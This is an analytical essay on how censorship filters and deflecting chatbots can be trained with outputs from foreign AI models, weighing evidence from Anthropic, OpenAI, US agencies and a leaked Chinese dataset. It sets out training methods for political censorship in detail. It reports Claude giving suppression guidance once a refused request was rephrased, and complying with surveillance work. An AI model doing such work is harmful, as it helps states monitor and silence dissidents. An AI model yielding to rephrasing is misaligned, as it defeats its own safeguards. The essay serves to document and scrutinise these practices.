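Chatbots trained to avoid unsafe content seldom write what a filter is supposed to catch. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the team solved this by having base models, which have not yet gone through post-training, write the unsafe replies. For political subjects, a censor can conveniently use an American chatbot instead. Its developer never trained it to avoid the history of a protest movement, so it will write a clear, well-organised account that the censor can label as banned.

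The labels need care because a frank answer to a question on a blocked topic may contain nothing the censor objects to. If all the banned examples come from an American model and all the allowed ones from a Chinese model, the filter can also reach a very low loss by recognising each model's prose style, and it will then fail on text that people write. Alibaba guarded against a similar shortcut by generating questions in pairs with the same structure, such as one about making a bomb and one about making a cake. The political equivalent would be a frank and an approved answer to the same question, similar in length and style. The same teacher could write both.

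Such a pair can also train the chatbot itself. A preference pair consists of two answers to one question, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. Here the frank answer would be the rejected one and a deflection the preferred one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised a way to train a model on preference pairs directly, without first building a separate reward model. For each pair the loss is:

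loss = −log σ(β × [log-ratio of the preferred answer − log-ratio of the rejected answer])

The log-ratio is calculated by dividing the probability that the model in training would write the answer by the probability that a frozen copy from before the training would, then taking the logarithm of the result. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The developer chooses β, which controls how close the model should stay to the frozen copy.

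This example uses β = 0.1. At the start the model and the copy are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5 = 0.693. If, after some training, the deflection has a log-ratio of +2 and the frank answer has one of −3, the model is about 7.4 times as likely as the copy to write the deflection and about a twentieth as likely to write the frank answer. The log-ratios now differ by 5, and multiplying by β gives 0.5, so the loss has fallen to −log σ(0.5) = −log 0.622 = 0.474.

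Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair affects the parameters in proportion to how wrongly the model still ranks the two answers. In the example, the pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.378 as the model learns. Training therefore concentrates on the questions the chatbot would still answer freely, which is useful to a censor.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would also give a loss of 0.474, even though training would have made the deflection less likely. A chatbot can therefore learn to avoid the frank answer without learning to give the approved one, and may end up writing something else. Fine-tuning it on the preferred answers first reduces this risk. Rafailov and colleagues recommend the same step when the model that wrote the answers is not available as a starting point, because their method assumes that the frozen copy resembles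 that model. This is the case for a student trained on another company's text.

This assumption limits the value of frank answers from abroad. A rejected answer teaches the student model most when the student might otherwise have written it, and the best source of such answers is the student itself before its political training. Frank answers from an American model are therefore fairly easy to replace, though they are still useful, especially to a developer whose own models are already too guarded to write them.

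### Deflections and rewrites written on instruction

The preferred reply in each pair is harder to obtain, because a frontier model will answer most political questions by default. But a developer can describe the reply it wants and have the model write it. If a user asks what happened to an imprisoned lawyer, a frank answer recounts the arrest and trial, while a deflection might describe the growth of legal aid. With enough of these deflections, the developer can fine-tune a chatbot to produce them without instructions in the prompt.

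Fine-tuning on target answers also uses cross-entropy, but applies it to every token, which is a word or part of one. The loss at each position is the negative natural log of the probability that the student assigns to the correct next token. If that probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the loss falls from 1.609 to 0.223. A 200-word reply has about 250 tokens and so provides about 250 corrections, whereas a yes-or-no label provides one. The corrections cover tone, structure and choice of subject, which a label cannot convey.

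Existing Chinese models show the forms these replies can take. *Refusal Steering* (2025) gives examples of models responding to political questions with narratives that follow the state's position, changes of topic, omissions and propaganda instead of answers. The paper uses a language model to recognise these evasions because searching for common refusal phrases misses them.

A teacher model can also rewrite a sensitive question into one that censors would allow. A question about a dissident, for example, might become a general question about the country's legal system. The developer could then train the chatbot to answer the safe question when a user asks the sensitive one. The developer could also use both questions to train a filter, so that it learns to block the sensitive one without blocking acceptable questions on related topics. Training the filter this way would reduce over-refusal,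 which Chinese assessors also check.

Developers routinely have models rewrite text in bulk for reasons unrelated to censorship. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one case. An early version of DeepSeek's model reasoned well, but people found its writing hard to follow. Human annotators rewrote some of its reasoning in a more natural style, a language model rewrote further examples to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the next version on thousands of these examples. The same procedure would work for political deflections, with a few dozen approved replies in place of the annotators' samples.

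Chinese researchers were publishing an American model's replies as reference answers by April 2023. In *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023) at Tsinghua University released Safety-Prompts, a collection of 100,000 Chinese prompts, each with a reply from GPT-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. They had paid people to write a smaller set of prompts, then used GPT-3.5-turbo to produce more like them. The collection had 10,000 prompts for each of seven areas, such as insults, crime and mental health, and 5,000 for each of six ways of tricking a chatbot. The researchers estimated that about 1.6 per cent of ChatGPT's responses were unsafe, and expected models trained on the collection to become considerably safer.

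Safety-Prompts is evidence that this method of safety training was ordinary and public, but not that ChatGPT wrote political deflections for Chinese developers. The researchers postponed releasing the prompts for their test's eighth area, "Sensitive Topics", which mainly concerned politics, so all 100,000 published prompts belong to other areas. As late as October 2024, *ChineseSafe* (2024) described political sensitivity as almost absent from existing Chinese safety tests. Developers who needed political data could find little in public and had to make their own.

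The Tsinghua results also suggest that ChatGPT's uninstructed replies would have been a weaker guide on politics than on other matters. ChatGPT came first overall with 98.4 out of 100, but it scored 90.0 on sensitive topics, behind two versions of the Chinese model ChatGLM at 93.5 and 93.9. The sensitive topics category went beyond what Chinese censors ban. In the researchers' example of a bad reply, a chatbot agrees that American military aid would intensify the war in Ukraine, and they fault it for tending to take sides.

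The method can remove censorship as well as add it. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions about subjects that are censored in China. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that the company identified about 300 of these subjects and used them to build a multilingual censorship detector. Perplexity used the detector to gather 40,000 user prompts, and trained the model on factual answers. Perplexity's model page, *R1 1776*, says the company checked for evasive replies using over 1,000 test examples, with human annotators and other models as judges. To add censorship instead, a developer would keep the list of subjects and the detector but replace the factual answers with approved ones.

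### Labels and scores under a supplied rulebook

A model can apply rules that it doesn't follow itself. A developer can give it a written policy and a text, ask whether the text breaks the policy, and use the model's judgement as a label.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (August 2023) recommends using GPT-4's labels to train smaller models for ordinary content moderation. Policy experts first write a guideline and label a small set of examples. GPT-4 then reads the guideline and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, clarify the guideline and try again. Once GPT-4's labels are good enough, it can label a large collection of texts, which a company can use to fine-tune a much smaller model. OpenAI claimed that this procedure cut the time for a policy change from months to hours, and noted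 that anyone with access to its paid interface could use it.

OpenAI contrasted the procedure with methods that rely on a model's own sense of what is safe. It also warned that biases from the model's training could affect the labels, so people still had to check them. Sun and colleagues had a related problem with an older OpenAI model, which they used to judge replies because ChatGPT sometimes refused to. Its judgements on some topics, including sensitive ones, became more accurate after they added one to three worked examples to the instructions.

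In the invented example of the 2,000 questions, instructions can make the American model's labels usable. Suppose the developer gives the model a list of blocked topics, and it marks 900 of the 1,000 questions on those topics but wrongly marks 100 harmless ones. Precision and recall are both 90 per cent. If the errors follow no pattern, a filter trained on these labels will assign values near p = 0.9 to blocked topics and p = 0.1 to harmless ones, so a cut-off of 0.5 separates them cleanly even though a tenth of the labels are wrong. The American model is still no more likely to refuse such questions when users ask them.

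Alibaba labelled much of the data for Qwen3Guard this way. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the team wrote annotation instructions, had several Qwen models apply them and combined the results by voting. With all categories combined, the labels for how unsafe a text was had an F1 score above 90 out of 100 against human labels. The team then split the data in half and trained a strict and a lenient filter on each half. If the two filters disagreed about a text in the other half, the team labelled it "controversial". Finally, the team used a larger Qwen model as a teacher to correct remaining errors, which raised the scores by about 0.5 to 1 point.

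The "controversial" label lets whoever runs the filter choose how strict to be. On the strict setting, which treats controversial texts as unsafe, the largest Qwen3Guard scores 88.6 on Alibaba's political prompts. On the loose setting it scores 72.3, so it evidently labels many of the prompts that Alibaba considers harmful as controversial rather than unsafe. An operator can use the same filter to restrict political content more tightly in one country than in another.

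A second version, Stream Qwen3Guard, checks a reply token by token while the chatbot is still writing, so it can stop the reply partway through. To train it, Alibaba needed to find the token at which each unsafe reply becomes unsafe. The team cut the reply off after each token and had several models complete it. They marked a token as that point if at least 85 per cent of the completions were unsafe or controversial and another model judged the text so far to be unsafe. The largest Stream Qwen3Guard model scores 88.9 on the political prompts and 90.9 on the political replies, about the same as the version that waits for the complete text.

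Newer filters take a written policy as input each time they run, so developers don't have to train a new filter for each policy. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes one of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025.

 

It labels content under whatever policy the user provides, as *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* explains. Because it is an open-weight model, a developer can run it without sending anything to OpenAI. *SingGuard* (2026) presents another adaptable filter, whose built-in risk categories include a detailed political one. This category covers political rumours, calls to overthrow a political system, distorted accounts of sensitive historical events and "malicious caricature" of officials. It also groups illegal assemblies and protests with riots.

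DeepSeek applied a written rulebook to its own chatbot. In the official service for R1, software first compares each user's message with a list of keywords. If one matches, the conversation goes to another DeepSeek model, V3, which checks the reply against 11 standards and can have it withdrawn. Most of the standards cover topics such as violence, fraud and medical advice, but one requires replies to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". That clause could cover all of China's political restrictions without naming any of them. The 28 types of risk in DeepSeek's published safety test include no political category.

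### Scores as a reward

Judgements made under a rulebook can also train the chatbot through a reward model. For R1, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe under its guidelines, and used them to train a reward model that scores one reply at a time. *DeepSeek-R1* does not identify who or what did the labelling. DeepSeek trained a separate reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 preference pairs, after V3 had judged each pair four times. It then used these scores to train the chatbot, with 12,000 questions devoted to harmlessness. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because the chatbot may start to exploit flaws in the reward model if it trains on these rewards for longer.

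The reward determines whether the chatbot learns to refuse or to deflect. Alibaba demonstrated this by training a small chatbot, Qwen3-4B, on harmful requests, using Qwen3Guard as the safety filter. In one version, the chatbot received 1 point if the filter classified both its reasoning and its reply as safe, and 0 otherwise. In the other, a second model scored how helpful the reply was, but an unsafe reply could score no higher than −10 and a refusal no higher than −5. The table shows the results, judged by an independent filter, WildGuard, when the chatbot answered without writing out its reasoning first.

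| Reward used in training | Replies judged safe | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Safety only | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Safety, helpfulness and a penalty for refusing | 98.1% | 5.3% |

When rewarded only for safety, the chatbot learned to refuse nearly everything, but adding the penalty for refusing taught it to give safe replies that were still responsive. A second judge, a large Qwen model, rated 86.5 per cent of those replies safe, a lower share than the first judge did. The requests came from a collection of attempts to get harmful help, so the experiment provides no evidence about politics. But if the filter's rules also banned criticism of the government, the same reward would favour replies that say something agreeable and leave the criticism out. A Chinese developer would have to switch off the penalty for questions that the standard requires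 a chatbot to refuse.

### Why instructions matter more than the teacher's own refusals

Rewrites and judgements made under a rulebook are much more useful to a censor than refusals or frank answers. A refusal depends on the rules of the company that trained the teacher model. When a developer instructs the teacher to rewrite or judge text, the developer's rules replace the company's, and the teacher contributes only its command of language and its ability to follow directions. How often a model refuses political questions is therefore a poor guide to how useful it would be to a censor.

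Rewrites carry more information per example than judgements because they show the chatbot what to write. But a reward model or filter trained on judgements can score any number of new replies, including the chatbot's own. A developer with a strong chatbot and a clear rulebook might need only judgements, while one whose chatbot deflects clumsily would want rewrites first. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek sought both from Claude, but does not connect the grading tasks with politics.

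It is less clear how much a foreign frontier model adds. Alibaba names only its own Qwen models for labelling, and DeepSeek used V3 to build the preference pairs for helpfulness and to review conversations. DeepSeek did use GPT-4o as a judge, but the paper describes this as part of testing the finished model, on 1,120 safety questions in Chinese and English. So by 2025 both companies had their own models that could do this kind of work. A stronger teacher might write smoother deflections or make fewer mistakes in less common languages, but neither company compares its own teachers with a foreign one on political data. The documented cases show that the methods are ordinary and work with domestic models, but they don't establish whether anybody needed Claude for them.

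### Propaganda needs persuasive text

A filter only has to recognise banned text, and a chatbot that deflects questions only has to avoid saying the wrong thing. A propaganda model has to persuade readers, or at least sound like someone worth listening to. Labelling text as "allowed" or "banned" cannot teach it to do that, because a dull slogan and a moving personal story may both be allowed.

The developer of such a model needs examples of persuasive writing for different audiences and in different voices. These serve as target answers, with the same token-by-token loss as for deflections. Preference pairs are also useful, but here both answers may support the government, and the preferred one is the one readers find more convincing. A chatbot that replaces an answer with the state's account of events is an intermediate case, since it needs approved content but ordinary prose is often good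 enough.

Propaganda is also harder to score than a filter, whose errors can be counted on a few thousand labelled texts. DeepSeek says that dependable reward models are difficult to build for tasks such as writing, and that a model in training may find ways to earn a high score without doing the task well. For tasks without a reliable score, the company relied on human-made examples and limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps. A propagandist would face a worse version of this problem, because persuasion depends on how readers react, and a text that another model rates as convincing may not persuade them.

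The quality of the teacher model matters more for propaganda than for filtering, because the student imitates the teacher's prose. Safety refusals are an obstacle to generating propaganda, but perhaps not a large one. In tests reported in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro refused a significant number of requests, and all three are now old. They were much more likely to refuse when the request called for a right-wing persona than for a left-wing one. They often disagreed about what else to refuse, so a request that failed with one model might well succeed with another.

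A propagandist with access to a frontier model that complies with their requests could also skip the training and publish its output. Training a student model makes sense for someone who expects to lose that access or doesn't want the frontier model's owner to see every post before publication.

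## What has been documented

Anthropic's accusation against DeepSeek, published on 23 February 2026, is the most specific public account of a company using another company's model to produce what looks like censorship data. The accusation consists of one bullet point and one sentence in a post about distillation in general, so its interpretation depends heavily on the exact wording.

### What Anthropic reported about DeepSeek

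Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, or about 1 per cent, to DeepSeek.

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's accounts used Claude for three purposes. They collected its reasoning, partly by asking it to imagine the thinking behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. They had it grade answers against a rubric, so that it served as a reward model. They also had it write censorship-safe alternatives to "politically sensitive queries", such as those about dissidents or party leaders.

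Anthropic attributed the campaign to DeepSeek with high confidence. The accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic used request metadata, the technical information sent with each message, to trace them to specific researchers at the company. Anthropic published neither the metadata nor the researchers' names. It said other companies had "in some cases" seen the same actors on their own platforms, but did not say whether DeepSeek was one of those cases.

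Anthropic observed the requests directly, because they arrived on a service it runs and monitors. It could not see what DeepSeek did with the text afterwards, so it inferred the purpose of the requests, saying that DeepSeek "likely" wanted the rewrites for training.

The post leaves out several facts that would help test the inference. Anthropic does not say how many of the 150,000 exchanges were political requests or when those requests arrived. The post's only sample prompt, an approximation of real ones, asks for data analysis. Anthropic also does not identify any released DeepSeek model that was trained on the rewrites. Its case against MiniMax is stronger in this respect because it detected that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could compare the campaign's timing with MiniMax's public product plans.

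Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear what Claude rewrote. Read literally, an alternative to a query is another query, such as a general question about China's courts in place of one about an imprisoned lawyer. Anthropic may instead have meant replies that deflect the original query. A developer can train a chatbot directly on deflections but would still need answers to rewritten questions.

Without access to DeepSeek's training data, outsiders can only look for traces in how its models behave. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, quoted in Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025), compared the original R1 with the update R1-0528 on China's territorial disputes in the South China Sea. The original answered in detail, with a slight tilt towards the official view. The update, released about four months later, gave less information and defended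 China's position much more emphatically. The model's training had evidently changed, but DeepSeek's staff or its own models could have written the new examples as easily as Claude. Anthropic gave no dates for the political requests, so outsiders also can't tell whether they came before or after this change.

### Other uses for the same requests

Training is the most probable purpose of these requests. The same accounts were collecting reasoning and grades, which developers use for training, and Anthropic traced the accounts to researchers. But other kinds of work could have produced the same requests.

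DeepSeek may have been writing test questions, such as those that the Chinese standard forbids a chatbot to refuse. A quick way to produce them is to have a capable model rewrite questions a censor would block into ones a censor would accept. DeepSeek would then have used Claude's rewrites to test its own chatbot. Testing and training can overlap, since developers can also train a model on test questions.

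Preparing for a compliance review creates a similar need on a larger scale. The regulator has reportedly asked for many more questions than the standard requires, and an employee who had to supply them would want a quick way to vary their wording.

Somebody testing a filter might also ask for rewrites that keep a question's sensitive meaning but avoid every word on the keyword list, to find out what the filter misses. "Censorship-safe" would then describe a question that gets past the censor, almost the opposite of what Anthropic supposed. The examples could still help strengthen the filter once the tester had found the gaps.

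The prompts would probably show how DeepSeek meant to use Claude's output. A request for training data would probably specify the approved line that a reply should follow, while a request for test questions might list the subjects in the standard. All of these uses would help DeepSeek comply with censorship rules, but only training would make Claude a teacher model, as distillation requires.

### How much 150,000 exchanges could achieve

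Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, replied to Anthropic's post the same day in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects. He wrote that 150,000 samples were "only scratching the surface" of what a substantial training experiment needs, and called the political part "minor stuff on completions for sensitive queries". Completions are replies, so Lambert evidently took Anthropic to mean deflections. He expected the samples to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next major model, and thought a small team had very likely made the requests without much of the company's training organisation knowing.

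Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together had obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens. At the same rate, DeepSeek would have obtained 1.5 to 3.75 billion, compared with 20 billion in the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3. Political rewrites are probably much shorter than the coding sessions that dominated the other two campaigns, so they would make up an even smaller share of the tokens.

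This argument is good for general ability but weaker for censorship, which takes far less data. Perplexity used 40,000 prompts to retrain R1 to answer questions that China censors, and DeepSeek devoted 12,000 questions to harmlessness in R1's reinforcement learning. If a tenth of DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude were political, there would be 15,000 of them, enough to affect a chatbot's behaviour on a narrow group of subjects. If only 1 per cent were, the 1,500 rewrites would be enough for a useful pilot project or to fill half of the standard's minimum question banks.

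Lambert's guess about a small team weakens the accusation more. A few researchers testing an idea would leave the same metadata as a company carrying out a plan, and many such experiments never reach a product. But his only evidence for the guess is the modest volume of requests, and he notes that DeepSeek may have made others that nobody tracked.

### Larger campaigns without political data

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes much larger campaigns, which it attributes with high confidence to seven Chinese developers. The attribution is again based mainly on information that only Anthropic holds.

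| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | What the developer sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Reasoning, software engineering and long tasks for its Qwen models |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | Reasoning, partly from its own customers' requests |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Reasoning, partly from its own customers' requests |
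| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Reasoning, grading and filtering of training data, computer security skills |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | New replies to its users' coding sessions and conversations, grading |
| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Transcripts bought from data vendors |
| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Transcripts gathered through its own proxy reseller |

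At DeepSeek's July rate, 150,000 exchanges would take about four hours. Both DeepSeek and Moonshot had begun passing some customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot presented Claude's answers as its own model's, and both companies extracted Claude's reasoning for training. DeepSeek picked out customers using coding tools such as Claude Code, so political questions were probably rare among the requests it passed on.

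Anthropic mentions no censorship data in its account of these campaigns. Zhipu's method was the closest to training a censorship system, because it used Claude to judge the outputs of Zhipu's models and score their training data. If Claude were given political rules to apply, the same work would produce labels for training a censorship filter, but Anthropic does not connect any of this work with politics.

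Anthropic does not withdraw the February accusation in its September document. That document covers only new campaigns and a small sample of the techniques involved, so the absence of further political rewriting proves little. Still, Anthropic was trying to draw attention to the dangers of distillation and would have had good reason to mention such rewriting on any scale. DeepSeek may have stopped or moved the work to its own models, or the requests behind the February accusation may always have been a sideline.

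Other American sources support the general pattern. In a memo to a House of Representatives committee on 12 February, OpenAI reported that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and had written code to collect outputs for distillation. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes both statements, but neither concerns political questions. Just Security treats OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures as parts of one pattern of extraction. On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). These statements make it more believable that DeepSeek covertly collected Claude's outputs, but they don't show what it wanted from questions about dissidents.

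### The US agencies' advisory and its dates

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns ...* (2026). They accuse six developers of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

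The agencies list nine kinds of knowledge and ability that DeepSeek took, including legal specialisation, rule-driven tasks, question answering, agentic functions (in which a model carries out a task over many steps), and creative and occupational writing. None of the nine is political. Political rewriting could fall under question answering or writing, but so could almost anything else people do with a chatbot.

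The dates in the DeepSeek passage conflict. The agencies date R1 to early 2025 and say DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on data it took from twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025. But Anthropic released Claude 3.7, one of the twelve, in February 2025, a month after R1 and even longer after the original V3. The list also includes three models released after that period, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September.

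DeepSeek kept the names R1 and V3 for later updates, such as R1-0528, so the agencies may have meant all the versions. Claude 3.7 would then fall within the period the agencies gave, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would still fall outside it. Perhaps an editor merged lists from different years. The passage does not show which models supplied data for the original R1, and it does not corroborate the accusation about political rewrites.

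### Political scoring and surveillance with Claude

The surveillance section of Anthropic's September document is more closely related to censorship than the section on distillation. In three of its cases, users had Claude judge, rewrite or invent political text. The section labels each group of users with a code beginning with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group".

GTG-14022 was an operation in China that had Claude play a "senior emergency public opinion analyst" serving the government. An automated pipeline took in 15 to more than 30 foreign news articles each day. Claude scored each article by political sensitivity and reworded it under fixed rules. For example, it changed "Taiwan government" to "Taiwan authorities" and put scare quotes around phrases such as "human rights violations". It then compiled the results into briefings for officials. Anthropic had medium confidence that a contractor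 with government clients ran the operation.

This technique is very close to producing censorship data, since Claude applied a political rulebook and wrote both scores and approved wording. At 15 to 30 articles a day, an operator who kept every article with its score would have roughly 5,000 to 11,000 labelled examples after a year, enough to start training a small filter model. But the scores went into briefings, and Anthropic reports no sign that anyone trained a model on them. The case shows that Claude would do this kind of work for a Chinese political client, but it does not show whether DeepSeek did anything similar with its rewrites.

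GTG-14021 covers three linked users in China's police and state security system. A municipal cyber police unit used Claude to monitor public sentiment, query a government surveillance database and write daily reports. Someone at a police academy had Claude name ten private citizens for "control", a term that included intercepting petitioners and summoning people for coercive talks. A state security bureau used it for daily briefings on dissidents abroad, asked it for details such as the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and wrote a manual so that colleagues could do the same.

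These users wanted Claude to help them watch and suppress people directly, without training another model. Their experience with refusals is still relevant to anyone collecting censorship data. Claude refused to write a weekly "stability maintenance" report, but gave usable guidance on suppression when the user rephrased the request. In another of the three cases, Claude complied over many sessions.

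Anthropic does mention training data in the case of GTG-54009. In June 2026 it banned an account used to build a commercial platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Whoever used the account was part of, or acting for, S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. Claude received about 25 posts at a time and returned each author's likely location, demographic group and political leanings, with confidence ratings. It also wrote posts for invented people who supported or opposed the Iranian government.

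Anthropic refers to a "synthetic training corpus" containing some of the invented account names, and to hashtags tracked by the operator's classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. It does not explain what the corpus was meant to train. Posts written to order for supporters and opponents already have political labels, so they would suit training a classifier of political opinion. Anthropic thought the more than 255 synthetic accounts were probably a stock of fake profiles for later use, which fits the vendor's other services. In either case, the platform was for finding and profiling people, and Anthropic describes no attempt to block or rewrite those people's posts.

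Outside evidence supports one detail, the kind of product on sale. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories found a brochure for an S2T surveillance product in leaked Colombian military files, and the brochure's description of the product closely matches what Anthropic saw. It does not confirm the training corpus.

### The leaked Chinese dataset

Some evidence that does not depend on an American AI company comes from an unsecured server in China. Marc Hofer of the newsletter NetAskari found the data there, and Colville examined it in China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025). Global Voices reports that the data totaled 300 gigabytes and included 133,000 pieces of content.

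The data consist of articles, mostly from February to December 2024, each paired with the same instruction to a language model. The instruction tells the model to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management" and put the article into one of 38 categories. Most categories are mundane, such as culture and sports. The three with the highest priority are military matters, current political affairs and social developments (which include emergencies and disputes over people's livelihoods). Taiwan's politics is the only explicit example in the category list.

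When the China Media Project pasted the instruction and an article into Chinese chatbots, the chatbots returned a category in a format that other software can read. The instruction can therefore be used to label political text automatically. The labels sort articles by subject but do not mark any as banned. The sorting was also somewhat inconsistent, as the chatbots put stories about officials sentenced for corruption in two different categories.

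What happened to the labels is unknown. An operator could have trained a smaller classifier on them or used them directly to route articles to the right desk. Xiao Qiang, who researches Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, described what a model "trained on such instructions" would do for the state's control of information, but he was describing a possibility. The server had links to Baidu, but the China Media Project could not confirm that Baidu had made the dataset and did not know whether the company or a regulator had drawn up the categories. The project had also looked at only a small portion of the data.

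Nothing in these accounts indicates that a foreign model was used. The instruction is in plain language and works with Chinese chatbots, so whoever wrote it could have labelled the whole collection without access to Claude or ChatGPT. The dataset is good evidence that people in China use language models to label text for monitoring opinion, but it is not evidence of illicit distillation.

### What OpenAI found on its own service

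OpenAI has published several reports about accounts it banned for similar work. One of them, *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025), describes a group, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a tool called the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to the pitches, the tool collected social media posts about Chinese politics, especially calls to attend human rights demonstrations, and passed the findings to the Chinese authorities. One user also had ChatGPT correct code that was apparently meant to run the tool. The model most often listed in the code for the analysis was a small version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, and OpenAI did not see the tool run on OpenAI's models.

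OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) also described two proposals. One user asked for project plans for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client, that could search for political, ethnic and religious content. Another user, probably connected to a government body, asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and issue warnings about Uyghurs classed as high-risk. ChatGPT helped with documents in both cases but did no monitoring. OpenAI could not confirm that any government body had used either system.

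OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how a person linked to Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to polish reports on "cyber special operations" against dissidents and foreign politicians. According to these reports, one province had 300 operators and had experimented with running DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on local machines. OpenAI matched some of the claimed operations to online posts but could not check the claims about the models.

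By June 2026, users were asking ChatGPT to design a whole surveillance system. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) includes a request to outline a system that would automatically collect "harmful" information from "key persons" on social media, analyse their videos and send out warnings. ChatGPT replied with about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it.

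In these cases, the users had ChatGPT draft, correct and advise. When they named a model for the analysis itself, it was usually an open-weight one that they could run themselves. This weakens the idea that Chinese security bodies depend on covert access to American chatbots for political labels. But OpenAI sees only what people type into its own service, and an operator who trained a filter on ChatGPT's answers might never mention that purpose in a prompt. OpenAI described the evidence in its October report as a limited snapshot.

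### Replies from DeepSeek, Chinese commentators and Beijing

DeepSeek did not immediately respond to requests for comment, Babu reported in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* for Reuters. None of the three companies had responded publicly by publication time, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Their silence is weak evidence of guilt, because an innocent company might also keep quiet to avoid a public discussion of how its chatbot handles questions about party leaders.

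Chinese commentary has concentrated on Anthropic's motives. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime. Tian spoke after Anthropic accused Alibaba in June, and attributed such accusations to "technological hegemony anxiety". He said that distillation was a widely used technique and that Chinese companies had advanced by using lawful data. Anthropic also accused SenseTime, three months after it accused Alibaba.

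Chen and Zhang also repeated Elon Musk's jibe that Anthropic had stolen training data "at massive scale", and mentioned the company's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over the use of their books. The settlement is a fair point against Anthropic's standing to complain, but it has no bearing on whether DeepSeek's researchers sent the requests. The article summarises the February accusation without mentioning the political rewrites.

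Tian's suspicion about motives has some basis. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and in its February post it used the accusations to argue for export controls on chips, which is a reason to want outside confirmation. But Anthropic had little to gain commercially from inventing the detail about dissidents, since copied coding skills threaten its business much more, and one would not expect a fabricated claim to include the hedge "likely".

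The Chinese government has denied the wider charge several times. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the White House's accusations groundless on 24 April, according to Chen and Zhang. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) responded on 27 July to American threats of sanctions, which followed the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries. These positions are compatible, because a company can distil its own models, but the claim that distillation is common does not address a complaint about covert access. After the agencies' advisory in September, spokeswoman Mao Ning attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded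 accusations and smears*.

### The cases compared

The grades in the table reflect how directly each case shows that one model's outputs were used to train a censorship system. A high grade requires evidence of both the political outputs and the training, and no case has evidence of both.

| Case | Source | Directness | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's censorship-safe rewrites | Anthropic, from its own records | Medium: political requests observed, training inferred | None for the political requests; OpenAI reports similar covert access |
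| Campaigns by seven developers | Anthropic, from its own records | Low: training on outputs, but no political data described | Partial: US agencies accuse most of the same companies; China denies it |
| List of what DeepSeek took | NSA, CISA and FBI | Low: no political item | Weak: the dates conflict |
| GTG-14022, opinion monitoring | Anthropic | Medium: political scores and rewording, but no known training | None |
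| GTG-14021, police and state security | Anthropic | Low: surveillance and briefings | None |
| GTG-54009, profiling platform | Anthropic | Medium: a training corpus, but for profiling | Partial: a leaked brochure describes a similar product |
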